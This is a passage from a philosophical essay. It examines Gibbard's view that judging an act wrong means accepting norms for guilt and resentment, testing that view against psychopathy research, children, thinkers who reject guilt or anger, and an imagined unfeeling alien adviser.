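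Björnsson and McPherson reply by describing another society, whose members identify with everyone an act affects but weigh up these people's preferences instead of simulating their emotions. They then become averse to the act and disposed to anger or guilt about it, much as we are. It seems that we could agree or disagree with them about what is wrong, although their attitudes don't arise in the way Kauppinen requires. Bob's case supports the weaker claim that a moral judge must be willing to take other people's positions into account, which people can do without simulating anyone's anger.

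A being with no emotions could not simulate them. Kauppinen allows that it might still make moral judgments by relying on others, as a colour-blind person can use colour words by relying on people who see colours. A whole society without emotions would have nobody to rely on. Kauppinen applies the idea of relying on others to many autistic people, questionably assuming that they never simulate other people's reactions, though he grants that the autistic animal scientist Temple Grandin is clearly capable of empathy.

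Kauppinen also considers a follower of Kant who sympathises with no one and concludes by reasoning alone that it is wrong to break a promise. He suggests that she may be relying on sympathy without realising it. If she isn't, he says, she has missed the point of morality and is not really making a moral judgment. But she would disagree about what that point is, and Kauppinen admits that the issue depends on whether reason can motivate people by itself.

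Björnsson and McPherson do not look for a single mark of moral judgment. They think that typical judgments of wrongness have five features:

- Aversion: the judge would prefer, other things being equal, that the act did not happen.
- Acceptance: she accepts that the act is wrong, and does not merely have the feeling that it is.
- Engagement: she treats her grounds as grounds for other people too, and is disposed to argue with those who disagree.
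- Typical grounds: she believes that someone intentionally harmed others or put them at risk, or failed to respect boundaries that help to sustain cooperation.
- Social hostility: she is disposed to treat the offender worse, which can mean anything from withholding small kindnesses to ostracism or violence.

A critic making an aesthetic judgment may also wish that a dancer had not ruined the performance, accept that verdict and argue for it. But her grounds concern how the dance looked, and she is likely to respond by recommending a different show.

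Björnsson and McPherson suggest that the five features occur together because each makes the others more likely. Hostility discourages people from threatening cooperation. People also direct some of it at bystanders who fail to share it, so that no one has to confront an offender alone. Guilt appeases other people and shows that the guilty person is worth cooperating with. This is speculation about human psychology, and Björnsson and McPherson acknowledge that it needs much more evidence.

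They hold that typical judges are disposed to hostility, whereas Gibbard holds that typical judges think hostility is warranted. Their description fits people who condemn in anger better than it fits a good-natured neighbour who is hardly ever hostile to anyone but thinks that the friend has every right to be furious.

Björnsson and McPherson can still count her as making moral judgments, because no particular feature is necessary. If someone's judgments are close enough to typical ones, we tend to treat them as judgments of wrongness, since arguing with that person may well bring our views closer together. The aliens who feel contempt are an easy case, because they have all five features and only the form of their hostility is unusual. The people who rely on prevention have little social hostility, but they have the other four features and a way of discouraging wrongdoing. At the other extreme,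 the British philosopher Philippa Foot describes someone who thinks that clasping one's hands three times a day is good in itself. We hesitate to call his view a moral one, because moral argument could not influence him. We may also be unsure about a group that objects to harming people only when they belong to a chosen elite. Björnsson and McPherson expect unclear cases, because they draw no sharp boundary.

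Expressivists who accept this account must concede that some states can count as judgments of wrongness because of their grounds and their sensitivity to moral reasoning, without any distinctive non-cognitive attitude. Björnsson and McPherson still regard the view as non-cognitivist, since typical judgments have a practical function and we classify the others by their relation to those. Gibbard could accept something similar, but he would have to say that accepting norms for guilt and resentment is typical of human judgments of wrongness, not that every such judgment consists in it.

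On this account, some individuals can also judge acts wrong without feeling aversion or hostility. Björnsson and McPherson compare judgments of wrongness with hearts and cars, which we classify by what they are for. A badly clogged heart is still a heart, and an artificial one may count if its makers intended it as a heart and it is similar enough to the usual kind. Likewise, an unmoved person may judge an act wrong if she is still learning, or if depression or brain damage has taken away feelings she used to have. She may also count if she takes herself to be agreeing and disagreeing with other moral judges and imitates them well enough, though Björnsson and McPherson think this case is less clear. They are more reluctant to include a whole community that has always classified acts only out of curiosity, because its judgments are neither undeveloped nor damaged versions of judgments that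 once moved anyone.

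## People who feel little guilt or reject it

Some real people raise the same problem as the imagined communities. People with psychopathic traits seem to feel less guilt than most. Young children call acts wrong before they have the concept of guilt. A few philosophers and religious writers have concluded, after careful thought, that guilt or anger is seldom or never warranted. All of these people probably feel at least some guilt or anger, but they are closer than the neighbour to a judge who feels neither.

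### Psychopathy and the test for moral rules

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers who study prisoners usually measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which covers both character and past offences. Lack of remorse is only one of many items, so a prisoner may score high mainly because he is reckless and has a long record.

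In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested psychopathic patients on a task originally designed for children. The experimenter describes transgressions, such as talking in class or pulling someone's hair, and asks whether each would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), children as young as three think that talking would then be fine, because the rule against it is only a convention, but that pulling hair would still be wrong.

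Blair's sample was small. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes its members as psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. They had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventions. They tended to treat the conventions as moral rules, although one might have expected them to dismiss moral rules as mere conventions. They denied that any of the transgressions would be acceptable, whoever allowed it.

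One explanation is that people who feel no empathy for a victim do not see her suffering as a reason not to hurt her even if the teacher allows it, so pulling hair and talking in class seem alike to them. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, mentions the less interesting possibility that the patients condemned everything to show they knew it was wrong to break rules.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this motive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* They compared 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to healthy people outside prison. They told the prisoners that the community regards only half of the listed acts as moral violations, and made them choose one category for each act, so nobody could do well by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he sorted the acts,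 but his IQ and some components of the psychopathy score helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

The components of the score matter more here than the total. May reports that the ones associated with lower accuracy were antisocial traits and emotional deficits, including a lack of guilt and remorse. So the part of the score closest to guilt had some connection with performance, though this doesn't show that the lack of guilt caused the mistakes.

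Even a perfect score would not show that a prisoner accepted any norms. An anthropologist could distinguish a foreign people's moral rules from their table manners without accepting either. The researchers told the prisoners how many of the acts the community condemns, which made it harder to cheat but also made the task more like a test of what they knew about other people's norms.

A poor score is also hard to interpret. May describes a study by Daniel Kelly and colleagues in which most participants thought physical abuse in military training was very bad only if government policy prohibited it. These participants were not psychopaths, yet they made the wrongness of serious harm depend on an authority. If ordinary people sometimes do this, failing to fit the expected pattern doesn't prove that someone has no grasp of morality.

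### What people with psychopathic traits judge for themselves

Other studies ask participants for their own verdicts. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined the results of 23 such studies, with 4,376 participants. They left out research on moral and conventional rules. In some of the studies, participants decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five people. In others, they considered whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and ranked the reasons for and against.

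The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so psychopathy accounted for about two per cent of the variation in people's answers. Correlations in individual samples ranged from −0.41 to 0.67. The average was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the small overall figure may be too high. *Rational, emotional, or both?* suggests that results varied partly because different components of psychopathy go with opposite answers to the sacrificial dilemmas.

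The unusual answers also probably don't all reveal a moral deficit. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to push the man as a sign of one, as is usual in this research. But a convinced utilitarian would push him too, and might feel terrible about it for the rest of her life. A person who gives this answer may have no difficulty accepting norms, but accept different ones from most people.

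Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, criticize the standard dilemmas for a different reason. They think the dilemmas test abstract principles, which someone could apply without responding emotionally to the victim's distress. When they separated causing fear from causing physical harm, psychopathy affected people's judgments about causing fear but made little difference to their judgments about physical harm. Someone could easily have learned that hitting people is wrong and still see little wrong with threatening them.

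A few results bear more directly on what people accept. Marshall and colleagues also combined six studies in which 4,294 participants said how much various concerns mattered to their moral judgments. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to preventing harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17), and slightly less to purity and authority. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) found that, among 222 male offenders, the more psychopathic ones showed less support for harm prevention and fairness.

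*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers that tried to separate knowledge of society's norms from personal standards. Some participants said whether they found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits gave unusual answers only because they misunderstood what society condemns, psychopathy should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that misunderstanding and personal standards both contributed, so some of these people apparently know norms that they do not share.

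All this evidence consists of what people say. For Gibbard, accepting a norm also involves tending to be governed by it, so we would need to know whether participants who concluded that they ought to feel guilty would tend to feel guilty. Neither dilemmas nor sorting tasks measure that. Maaike Cima and colleagues studied psychopathic offenders and concluded that the offenders know right from wrong but do not care. If the offenders also do not care whether they feel what they think they should, Gibbard would have to say that they know moral norms without accepting them.

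But people who feel less guilt than others may still feel some. Many of the participants in these studies were students or members of the public who merely scored higher than others on a questionnaire. Research on empathy suggests how large such differences are. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, a meta-analysis of 477 records, found that people who scored higher in psychopathy shared other people's feelings less, but only by 0.4 of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, many people in the more psychopathic group would have more empathy than the average person in the other group. The difference may well be larger for guilt, but we can't assume that people who score higher in psychopathy feel none.

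There is even less reason to think that such people never feel resentment. *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which people with more psychopathic traits were less willing to punish others for unfair behaviour, especially if they had to pay to do so. The researchers attributed this more to self-interest than to a failure to notice the unfairness. A person can resent being cheated and still think that revenge isn't worth it.

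### Children who do not yet have the concept of guilt

Nichols objected to Gibbard that young children judge acts wrong before they acquire the concept of guilt. Research on moral and conventional rules supports the claim that they make such judgments early. According to May, children in many cultures and social classes distinguish hitting from breaches of convention from about the age of four. They think hitting is more serious, less permissible, and wrong in other places as well as at their own school, and they explain why by mentioning the victim's welfare or rights. These responses seem enough to show that a child thinks hitting is wrong.

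Gibbard (2006), in *Moral feelings and moral concepts*, replies that young children's concepts are only "near-moral". If the only thing missing is the concept of guilt, calling the children's concepts incomplete assumes that "wrong" involves guilt, which Nichols denies. One could protect almost any definition in this way. A philosopher who defined "wrong" as "forbidden by God" could say that children from families without religion have near-moral concepts until they learn about God.

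Gibbard would have a better case if the child also used the word differently from adults. Suppose she calls every false statement a lie, including her father's honest mistake about when the shop closes. We would say she hadn't quite grasped what a lie is, however we thought lying should be defined. Now suppose young children could not understand that an act can be wrong even when the person who did it is not to blame, for example because a medicine had confused him. Suppose also that they came to understand this as they learned to think about guilt. Gibbard could explain why the two abilities developed together, and he would have evidence for his reply that did not depend on his definition.

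If children learned to talk about guilt but their judgments otherwise stayed the same, "near-moral" would look like just a label for a case that doesn't fit Gibbard's theory. The evidence on conventions somewhat favors Nichols, because children make so many of the adult distinctions so early. But it isn't conclusive, since it concerns which rules depend on authority and has little bearing on excuses. As it stands, Gibbard's reply is consistent, but it relies on the theory it is meant to defend.

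Children and psychopaths create different difficulties for Gibbard's view. A child may feel guilty without being able to think about guilt, so she can't yet accept a norm that she understands as a norm for guilt. A psychopath may be able to explain what guilt is and when people expect it, but feel little guilt for such a norm to govern.

### Whether moral judgment needs emotion

Philosophers have long argued about whether moral judgment depends on feeling or on reason. Eggers (2022) explains in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that eighteenth-century rationalists such as Richard Price compared moral judgment to arithmetic or to sight, while David Hume and Adam Smith thought it consisted of feelings or desires. The current dispute is partly about experiments. Prinz (2007) argues in *Is Morality Innate?* that emotions are what make a norm moral, and counts Gibbard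 as a supporter of this approach. May thinks that moral judgment comes mostly from reasoning, which is often unconscious, and that nobody has shown feelings to be necessary or sufficient for it.

Several experiments seem to support Prinz. Researchers sat people at a filthy desk or exposed them to a foul smell, to make them feel disgust unrelated to the acts they were judging. In one study, hypnotised participants felt disgust whenever they read a certain word. Those who read the word in a story about bribery rated the bribery's wrongness at 91 out of 100 on average, and the others rated it at 79.

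May points out that both groups condemned the bribery, so the disgust at most made an existing verdict harsher. He also cites a meta-analysis of 51 such experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, which found only a very small effect overall and none in the unpublished studies. Prinz and a colleague tried to induce anger, which matters more to Gibbard, by playing irritating noise through headphones. Their participants judged certain offences slightly more harshly, but this may be because the noise distracted them from the details of the stories.

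Nichols has his own version of the view that emotion makes a norm moral. He found that people treated disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting into a napkin at dinner, somewhat more like moral offences than other breaches. They judged the disgusting breaches more serious and their wrongness less dependent on what the host allowed. But people especially prone to disgust did not find the spitting less permissible than others did. A later study by Edward Royzman and colleagues, which used a much larger sample and measured proneness to disgust two weeks before asking about the offences, did not reproduce Nichols's result.

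May grants that psychopaths probably have some deficit in moral understanding, but he doubts that missing emotions fully explain it. Psychopaths also tend to be impulsive, inattentive and deluded about their own abilities. In one case from Hare, an old man surprised a burglar and would not stop screaming. The burglar beat him until he was quiet, then lay down to rest and woke to find the police there. His behavior showed very poor judgment as well as callousness.

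May adds that psychopathy develops early in life, so it may show that children need emotions to direct their attention while they learn about morality, not that adults need them for each judgment. He cites evidence that damage in adulthood to a part of the brain involved in emotion mainly affects motivation and leaves moral judgment largely intact.

May's evidence is a weaker objection to Gibbard than to a philosopher who thinks that moral judgments are feelings. The neighbour can judge calmly, after reasoning unconsciously about what the man intended and what happened to his friend, and still be reaching a conclusion about whether guilt and resentment make sense. We would expect such a conclusion to depend on people's intentions. For the same reason, Gibbard would gain little if Prinz were right about the experiments. If a dirty desk makes someone judge more severely, a feeling has influenced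 her verdict, but this doesn't show that her verdict is about whether any feeling is apt.

Clavien's doubts about reducing morality to anger and guilt, and about normative governance, are more relevant because they concern Gibbard's own assumptions. Gibbard could answer the first doubt by adding other emotions, such as contempt or disgust, to his definition. The second is more serious, because adding emotions would not help if people's conclusions about what to feel had no influence on what they felt. The evidence about people who feel little guilt does not settle whether such conclusions have an influence, because these people might rarely feel guilty either because they rarely think they should or because thinking so has little effect on them.

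### People who reject guilt or anger on reflection

A person may also feel guilt and anger as much as anybody but decide that one of them is never warranted. Glen Pettigrove and Koji Tanaka (2014) discuss two writers who rejected anger, the Indian Buddhist monk Śāntideva and the early Christian monk John Cassian, whom they regard as representative of many thinkers in Eastern and Western traditions. Such thinkers do not seem to have given up moral judgment, since they can tell acts that require expiation from those that do not.

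The American philosopher Gilbert Harman makes a similar case about guilt in "Guilt-Free Morality" (2009). According to *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt*, he argues that serious feelings of guilt are not an integral part of morality, because people who are basically moral may never have them and yet consistently act well. The admirable people Harman describes regret their moral mistakes, apologise, try to make amends and sincerely promise not to do it again, but they do not feel guilty.

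Gibbard's definition seems to imply that Harman and the monks either think that nothing is wrong, as a general moral sceptic does, or contradict themselves. This is an uncharitable view of careful thinkers.

Mason, whose analysis seems to have the same consequence, replies that most of these people have not rejected the emotions he means. Pettigrove and Tanaka describe anger as a desire to lash out and to see the other person suffer pain, abuse or disgrace, preferably at one's own hands. The guilt Harman objects to is a painful state that involves humiliation and self-punishment. Mason defines resentment and guilt as emotions that aim at amends, not retaliation or self-punishment. Harman's "regret" may therefore be the emotion Mason calls guilt.

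This reply works well for Harman. A man who is sorry that he left his friend waiting, wants to put it right and resolves to be more reliable seems to lack only a kind of self-torment that nobody needs to recommend. But Gibbard would have more trouble using the same reply for the monks, because on his biological account anger tends towards retaliation, which is what they object to. He could replace anger with Mason's gentler resentment, but if that emotion already contains a moral thought, his definition may become circular again.

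He could also ask why the monks reject anger. A monk who gives up anger because it destroys his peace of mind or leads to cruelty could still think the promise-breaker deserved anger. The difficulty remains for a monk who thinks no one ever deserves anger, however badly they behave.

Gibbard has another possible reply, based on Harman's exact words. Harman says that guilt is not warranted "for people who have adequate motivation to act morally" without it. Gibbard's definition concerns someone who breaks a standard because he is not sufficiently motivated to keep it, and the man who stayed at home to watch the match fits this description. Harman could therefore agree that guilt was apt for this man, while denying that good people need to feel it about their honest mistakes. But this reply would fail if Harman thought that a normally reliable woman who once broke a promise out of laziness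 should feel only regret.

Mason allows that Harman may be rejecting guilt even in the milder sense. If so, Mason thinks Harman overlooks how much an apology achieves by expressing guilt, and so is mistaken about which concept of wrongness would be most useful to us. Mason can say this because he offers his analysis partly as a proposal for how we should use the word "wrong." Calling Harman mistaken in this way is a milder charge than self-contradiction, but it concedes that he may be using the word competently in its ordinary sense. Someone who wanted to know what people already mean by "wrong" could therefore take Harman as a counterexample to the analysis.

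People who reject these emotions can still accept norms about them. Suppose a monk feels a flash of anger when another monk takes his place at table, thinks it unwarranted, and finds that it fades. A norm has governed his feeling, much as Gibbard's reflection about the cake might calm his resentment. The monk's norm forbids anger where the neighbour's permits it, but he does feel the anger that his norm forbids.

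## Whether a judge who feels neither can accept norms for guilt and resentment

Suppose a judge, unlike the monk, has never felt guilt or resentment and has no unfelt state that plays the same role. She is still fond of people, enjoys an argument and keeps most of her promises. When she hears about the man who stayed at home to watch the match, she says, "That was wrong." Gibbard's theory seems to imply that she is not really judging it wrong.

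### An argument that she cannot

1. To judge an act wrong is to accept norms for guilt and resentment.
2. Accepting a norm involves a tendency to be governed by it.
3. Being governed by a norm for a feeling involves a tendency to have that feeling.
4. This judge has no tendency to feel guilt or resentment.
5. So she cannot judge any act wrong.

Gibbard states the first premise in almost these words. The second comes from his definition of acceptance as whatever state produces both avowal and governance. The fourth describes the judge. The third goes a little beyond what he says, so the argument is based on his theory but is not his own.

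The closest published support for that premise is Nye's view that judgments about what to do, believe or feel put causal pressure on our acts, beliefs and feelings. This pressure can fail, as when people think they ought to get up when the alarm rings but stay in bed. But if someone's state exerted no such pressure, Nye says, we would not count her as making a judgment of this kind. He contrasts these judgments with ordinary beliefs. Learning that a jacket is made of cotton will lead you to buy it only if you want a cotton jacket, whereas judging that you have reason to buy it can lead you to buy it without a further desire to do whatever you have reason to do.

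One could resist the argument by loosening the connection between acceptance and governance. Sinnott-Armstrong considers a reading of Gibbard on which acceptance is the state that causes avowal and governance when they occur, but can exist without causing either. The unfeeling judge might then accept norms that never affect her. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that, on this reading, Gibbard has not explained what makes this the same state when it has no effects, or how we could find out that anyone was in it. *Expression and Guidance in Schroeder's Expressivist Semantics* gives expressivists another reason to dislike this reading. One of the main attractions of expressivism is its very simple explanation of why normative judgments guide acts and attitudes, which it could not offer if acceptance need not guide anything.

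The looser reading does distinguish a missing tendency from a blocked one. Nye describes a severely depressed person who still thinks that knowledge is good and worth wanting but has no desire for it. This person has the judgment, and presumably the pressure, but the depression is stronger. Björnsson and McPherson similarly point out that a car with clamped wheels is still a car. A woman who takes a drug that flattens all her feelings may retain a tendency to feel guilty that cannot show itself until she stops taking it. If she does, the argument does not apply to her, because its fourth premise is false of her. From outside, though, she might look the same as someone who never had the tendency.

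### Norms for grief and for fear in battle

People often accept norms for feelings they will never have. A woman with no children may think that a parent whose child has died has every reason to grieve for years, and so argue with an employer who wants a bereaved father to cheer up. A seventy-year-old pacifist may think that terror is warranted under shellfire, and so complain when a newspaper calls a trembling soldier a coward. Both clearly accept these norms, although she will never lose a child and he will never see a battle.

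These cases don't yet refute the third premise, because the tendency Gibbard has in mind is conditional. For him, people work out in discussion "how to feel in absent situations", and governance shows when they meet similar ones. If the woman did have a child who died, she would probably grieve. The judge who feels neither guilt nor resentment is different because she may actually have faced the relevant situation. She may once have left a colleague waiting for no good reason, known exactly what she had done, and felt nothing.

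A better test is someone who lacks the capacity for the feeling. Suppose an injury in infancy left a military judge unable to feel fear. She tries a soldier who shook so badly under fire that he could not load his rifle. She says his fear was apt, acquits him of cowardice and reprimands the officer who mocked him. If she learned that the soldier had known the enemy were firing blanks, she would say his fear was out of proportion and might reach a different verdict. Her view about when fear is apt explains what she says, whom she defends and whom she criticises, though it never makes her afraid.

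A defender of the premise could reply that only norms for acts govern the judge, such as a norm against punishing people for apt fear. But she can't apply that norm without a view about when fear is apt. Her view may amount to accepting a norm, or it may only be an opinion about what other people accept, like an anthropologist's.

Nye's example of the jacket helps here. If the military judge defends the soldier only because she wants promotion and knows that the public sympathises with him, a belief about public opinion and an ordinary desire explain everything she does. But if she defends him when the public is against him, argues with colleagues who think all fear is weakness, and changes her mind when they catch her in an inconsistency, she has most of what Gibbard includes in accepting a norm. His account of governance mentions what people do and think as well as what they feel, so its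 wording allows that she accepts the norm. Nye's account of acceptance seems less compatible with this, since he would expect her state to be capable of producing fear.

The premise also fails for norms that merely permit a feeling. Sinnott-Armstrong observes that he can believe he is permitted to go skydiving without being at all motivated to go, and permission to resent someone is similar. The neighbour's norm requires the man who stayed at home to feel guilt, but it probably only permits her to resent him. If she doesn't, she has made no mistake about how to feel, so a judge who never resents anyone never violates a norm that only permits resentment. Such a norm can still govern her by affecting how she treats other people's resentment. When the brother says that the friend is being oversensitive, for example, she may tell him that the friend has every right to be angry.

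Gibbard's definition combines guilt for the wrongdoer with resentment for everybody else, and the argument affects the two differently. The argument shows that the unfeeling judge cannot accept norms for the man's guilt and the friend's resentment only if every norm for a feeling must be able to produce that feeling in whoever accepts it. It is much stronger when she has broken a promise herself, because the norm then requires her to feel guilt, and she has no tendency to feel it.

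### Three kinds of norm about human feelings

Perhaps, then, an unfeeling judge can accept norms about human feelings but none about its own. Let the judge now be a visitor from another species, who lives among humans and works as an adviser in the hospital. It might accept any of the following:

- *A norm for humans.* Guilt is apt for a human being who breaks a promise for his own amusement, and resentment is apt for other human beings.
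- *A norm for agents able to feel guilt.* Guilt is apt for any such agent who breaks a promise for its own amusement, whatever its species.
- *A plan for being human.* The adviser plans to feel guilty for the case of being a human who has broken such a promise, and to feel resentment for the case of being a human who hears about it.

Suppose the adviser promises to drive the friend to his next appointment but stays home to finish a puzzle. Can the adviser judge that it acted wrongly?

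Even if the adviser accepts only the norm for humans, it could judge its own act wrong. Under Gibbard's definition, an act is wrong if "an agent in a normal frame of mind" would be to blame for violating the standard it violates out of indifference, whether or not guilt is apt for the person who actually did it. This is why the man whose medicine had left him listless acted wrongly although he was not to blame. The adviser could reason that a standard forbids breaking promises for one's own amusement, that a human in a normal frame of mind would be to blame for violating it out of indifference, and that it was therefore wrong to stay at home with the puzzle. The adviser would not have to think that it ought to feel guilty.

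This extends Gibbard's definition to a case it was not made for, and the extension must be limited to agents to whom the standard applies. A human being in a normal frame of mind who killed a hiker for food would be to blame, but we do not think a tiger acts wrongly when it kills one, because the standard does not apply to tigers. It plausibly applies to the adviser, which makes promises, understands that people rely on them and can decide to keep them.

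The meaning of "normal" is a further difficulty. Lacking the capacity for guilt is unusual in a human being but normal in the adviser's species. If the agent in Gibbard's test must be normal for its own kind, the adviser has to ask whether another member of its species would be to blame, and a norm for humans does not settle that question.

In *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Kurth (2014) notices a related gap in Gibbard's second book. Gibbard says we should trust people's judgments about how to live only if, among other things, they have a normal mental constitution, in the statistical sense. He does not say whether "normal" means normal in the actual world or would change if people like the emperor Caligula outnumbered the rest of us. The "normal frame of mind" concerns when agents are to blame, not whom to trust, but it can be read in the same two ways. It seems best to let the adviser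 use a human standard, because its norm is about human guilt and resentment.

Limiting the norm to agents able to feel guilt is less arbitrary than limiting it to a species. The norm would also apply to the adviser's feelings if the adviser ever began to have them. Until then, the adviser could judge its own act wrong in the same indirect way, by considering an agent able to feel guilt. But the norm also implies, awkwardly, that a man wholly incapable of guilt is never to blame in Gibbard's sense, however coldly he cheats people, because it never counts guilt as apt for him. The neighbour would probably say that he of all people ought to feel guilty.

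Not every theory of this type allows the roundabout reasoning. Mason defines an act as wrong for an agent if it violates standards that "the agent" would be blameworthy for violating without an excuse. So the adviser has to consider whether it would itself be blameworthy, not whether a human in its place would be. It might still be able to call its act wrong, because Mason gives indignation the central role in blame, and other people's indignation at the adviser might be fitting even if guilt were not.

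The simplest way to put an unfeeling judge's view into the language of Gibbard's second book seems to be as a plan for being human, but it is easy to mistake a prediction for such a plan. Kurth distinguishes asking what we would do in another person's place from asking what to do there. The first question calls for a prediction. If the adviser says that it would feel guilty if it were human, it may only be reporting what it knows about human psychology. To have the plan, it must endorse feeling guilty in that situation.

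Another problem is whose standards the planner uses. Daskal imagines a psychopath, Mortis, who prefers to murder and takes advice only from an idealised, equally murderous version of himself. Planning for the case of being Mortis means planning for having a mind that could not see what is wrong with murder. Daskal concludes that Gibbard would have to approve of murder in this case and could not call Mortis mistaken.

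Kurth is not sure that the plan must be for murder, but he thinks Gibbard has an answer even if it must. We can assess planners as well as plans. After imagining ourselves as Mortis, we return to our own point of view, from which we are confident that murder is wrong. We then conclude that Mortis's abnormal constitution makes him an untrustworthy judge and give his opinions no weight. Daskal would still object that murder remains the thing for Mortis to do. Kurth replies that Gibbard openly accepts a modest kind of objectivity, so the objection assumes what Gibbard denies.

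The adviser faces a similar problem when it plans for being the man who watched the match. If it took on all his dispositions and followed them, it would plan to enjoy the result and feel no guilt. So it can't conclude that he ought to feel guilty merely by imagining that it is human. It must judge him from its own point of view, as we judge Mortis. According to Gibbard's theory, our confidence in such judgments is partly a readiness to feel guilt and resentment. The adviser feels neither, so it has to rely on its other attitudes, such as its opposition to breaking promises and its willingness to defend people who resent broken promises.

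When the adviser considers its own broken promise, it can plan to feel guilty in the case where it is a human who did the same thing. It can infer from this plan that the act was wrong, but only by using Gibbard's definition. A plan to feel guilty as itself would be a more direct judgment. But people do not ordinarily plan to do what they are certain they can't do, so this plan would make sense only if guilt could be apt for a being unable to feel it.

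### Whether guilt can be apt for those who cannot feel it

A feeling can be apt even if the person cannot have it at the moment, because calling a feeling apt is different from ordering someone to have it. A woman too exhausted to feel anything at her father's funeral may correctly think that his death warrants grief. Nye's depressed man may be right that knowledge is worth wanting.

Both of these people could have the feeling at other times, while the adviser never could. A tiger can't feel guilty either, and guilt isn't apt for tigers. But the adviser has done everything that would make guilt apt in a human being. It gave its word, knew that the friend was relying on it, and preferred its puzzle. If it somehow did feel guilty, we would have no reason to call the guilt unwarranted.

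It is less clear that the adviser *must* feel guilty, in Gibbard's sense that it would be unfitting not to. If the neighbour let a friend down and felt nothing, we would suspect that she cared too little about him, because people who care about their friends normally feel guilty when they fail them. We couldn't conclude this about the adviser, because it might be very fond of the friend and show it by rearranging its week to drive him to every later appointment. So the adviser can fall under a norm that permits guilt, but probably not under one that requires it.

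The human cheat who cannot feel guilt differs from the adviser if he cannot feel it because he cares about nobody. We can then criticise him on the same ground as the neighbour, and with more reason. Some philosophers think we can call such a person cruel but cannot properly hold him accountable, because he cannot recognise the demands that other people make of him. If they are right, his inability to feel guilt does not excuse him by itself, since someone could lack guilt and still recognise those demands.

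The adviser does recognise them, which affects whether resentment towards it is apt. On Mason's account, part of the aim of resentment is to make its target feel guilty. The friend can't achieve that with the adviser, but he may get an explanation, an apology of a kind and a lift next time, so his resentment would be partly frustrated but not pointless. If resentment is apt and guilt isn't required, the adviser satisfies only part of Gibbard's formula for blame, and the formula leaves open what we should say about such an agent.

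### Borrowed judgment

All this assumes that the adviser means the same thing by "wrong" as the neighbour does. The adviser could borrow her meaning. If a musical friend tells a woman with no ear for pitch that the second violin was flat, she can repeat the claim and mean the same thing by "flat" as her friend does. She would be mistaken if the violin was in tune.

Björnsson and McPherson describe a similar move, in which expressivists say that unusual judges count as making moral judgments because they intend to address the same issue as normal members of their community. A defender of Gibbard could say this of young children and of philosophers who reject guilt, since both mean to take part in a practice in which other people do accept norms for guilt and resentment. Blackburn once suggested something like this when he proposed looking for the attitude that gives moral words their public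 function and setting aside differences between individuals.

Borrowing takes more than using the words. Sinnott-Armstrong mentions a woman who says "Watch your head" to people in a doorway only because her boss told her to. She gives a warning without expressing acceptance of any norm about watching one's head. Similarly, an adviser that said "wrong" only because the hospital paid it to would not be expressing acceptance of a moral norm. Even a sincere speaker may fall short. In *Sentiment, intention, and disagreement*, Nichols reports that D'Arms thinks children lack moral concepts although they can use moral language to some extent. If D'Arms is right, a borrower must understand a good deal of what she is joining, as well as intend to join in, to be a moral judge.

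Borrowing makes the argument's first premise harder to keep. If the adviser judges an act wrong because of its relation to other judges, then judging an act wrong does not always consist in accepting norms for guilt and resentment oneself. Gibbard could preserve a strict definition by saying that borrowers make moral judgments only in an extended sense. But the adviser would disagree with the man's brother about the broken promise, offer him reasons and perhaps persuade him. "In an extended sense" would then refer only to the adviser's lack of feeling, without identifying anything missing from the discussion.

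Björnsson and McPherson ask why we should count unmoved judges as making moral judgments at all, since we are unlikely to reach agreement with people who care about none of the usual moral reasons. They answer by comparing moral judgments to hearts. They say a psychopath who imitates other judges well enough may count as a moral judge, just as an artificial heart counts as a heart.

The comparison with an artificial heart gives more support to the claim that the adviser makes moral judgments than to the same claim about the psychopath. An artificial heart pumps blood, whereas a plastic model only looks like a heart, and someone who repeats moral words but is never influenced by them resembles the model. If the adviser usually keeps its promises, objects when others break theirs and takes back criticism it can't defend, it does much of what moral judgment ordinarily does, by a different mechanism.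 Björnsson and McPherson don't draw this distinction, but it fits their view that function matters more than any particular feeling.

They also suggest that when one person has two states that might each count as judging an act wrong, we should count only the one that better fits the usual function. The adviser has an opinion about what humans condemn, but it also opposes breaking promises itself and is ready to argue for that position. Its opposition is the better candidate. If it had only the opinion about humans, it would be hard to distinguish from the anthropologist.

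If a judge's norms are explicitly about human feelings, it may be unclear whether the judge has moral views of its own. Björnsson and McPherson observe that some people avoid confronting others with their own moral judgments and say only what is wrong for a particular person or culture. The more consistently they do this, the less clear it is that they have moral views. An adviser that always said "wrong by human standards" would raise the same doubt. To remove it, the adviser would have to be willing to say that the man should have gone and that his friend is right to resent him, and to maintain this when a human disagreed.

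A whole community can't borrow in this way if it has nobody to borrow from. Björnsson and McPherson describe such a community, whose members classify acts only out of curiosity. They might record that a man broke his promise to watch a match as a birdwatcher records a heron, and no such record has ever moved any of them.

This does not count against every community without guilt and resentment. According to Björnsson and McPherson, we tend to deny that a word expresses judgments of wrongness if its use has no connection with any way of discouraging the acts it is applied to. In the society that tries to prevent broken promises, the word's use has such a connection, although members impose no sanctions. The curious community's word does not express judgments of wrongness because it has no practical role, and it would still have none if the members had strong feelings about something else.

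### Four judges and one promise

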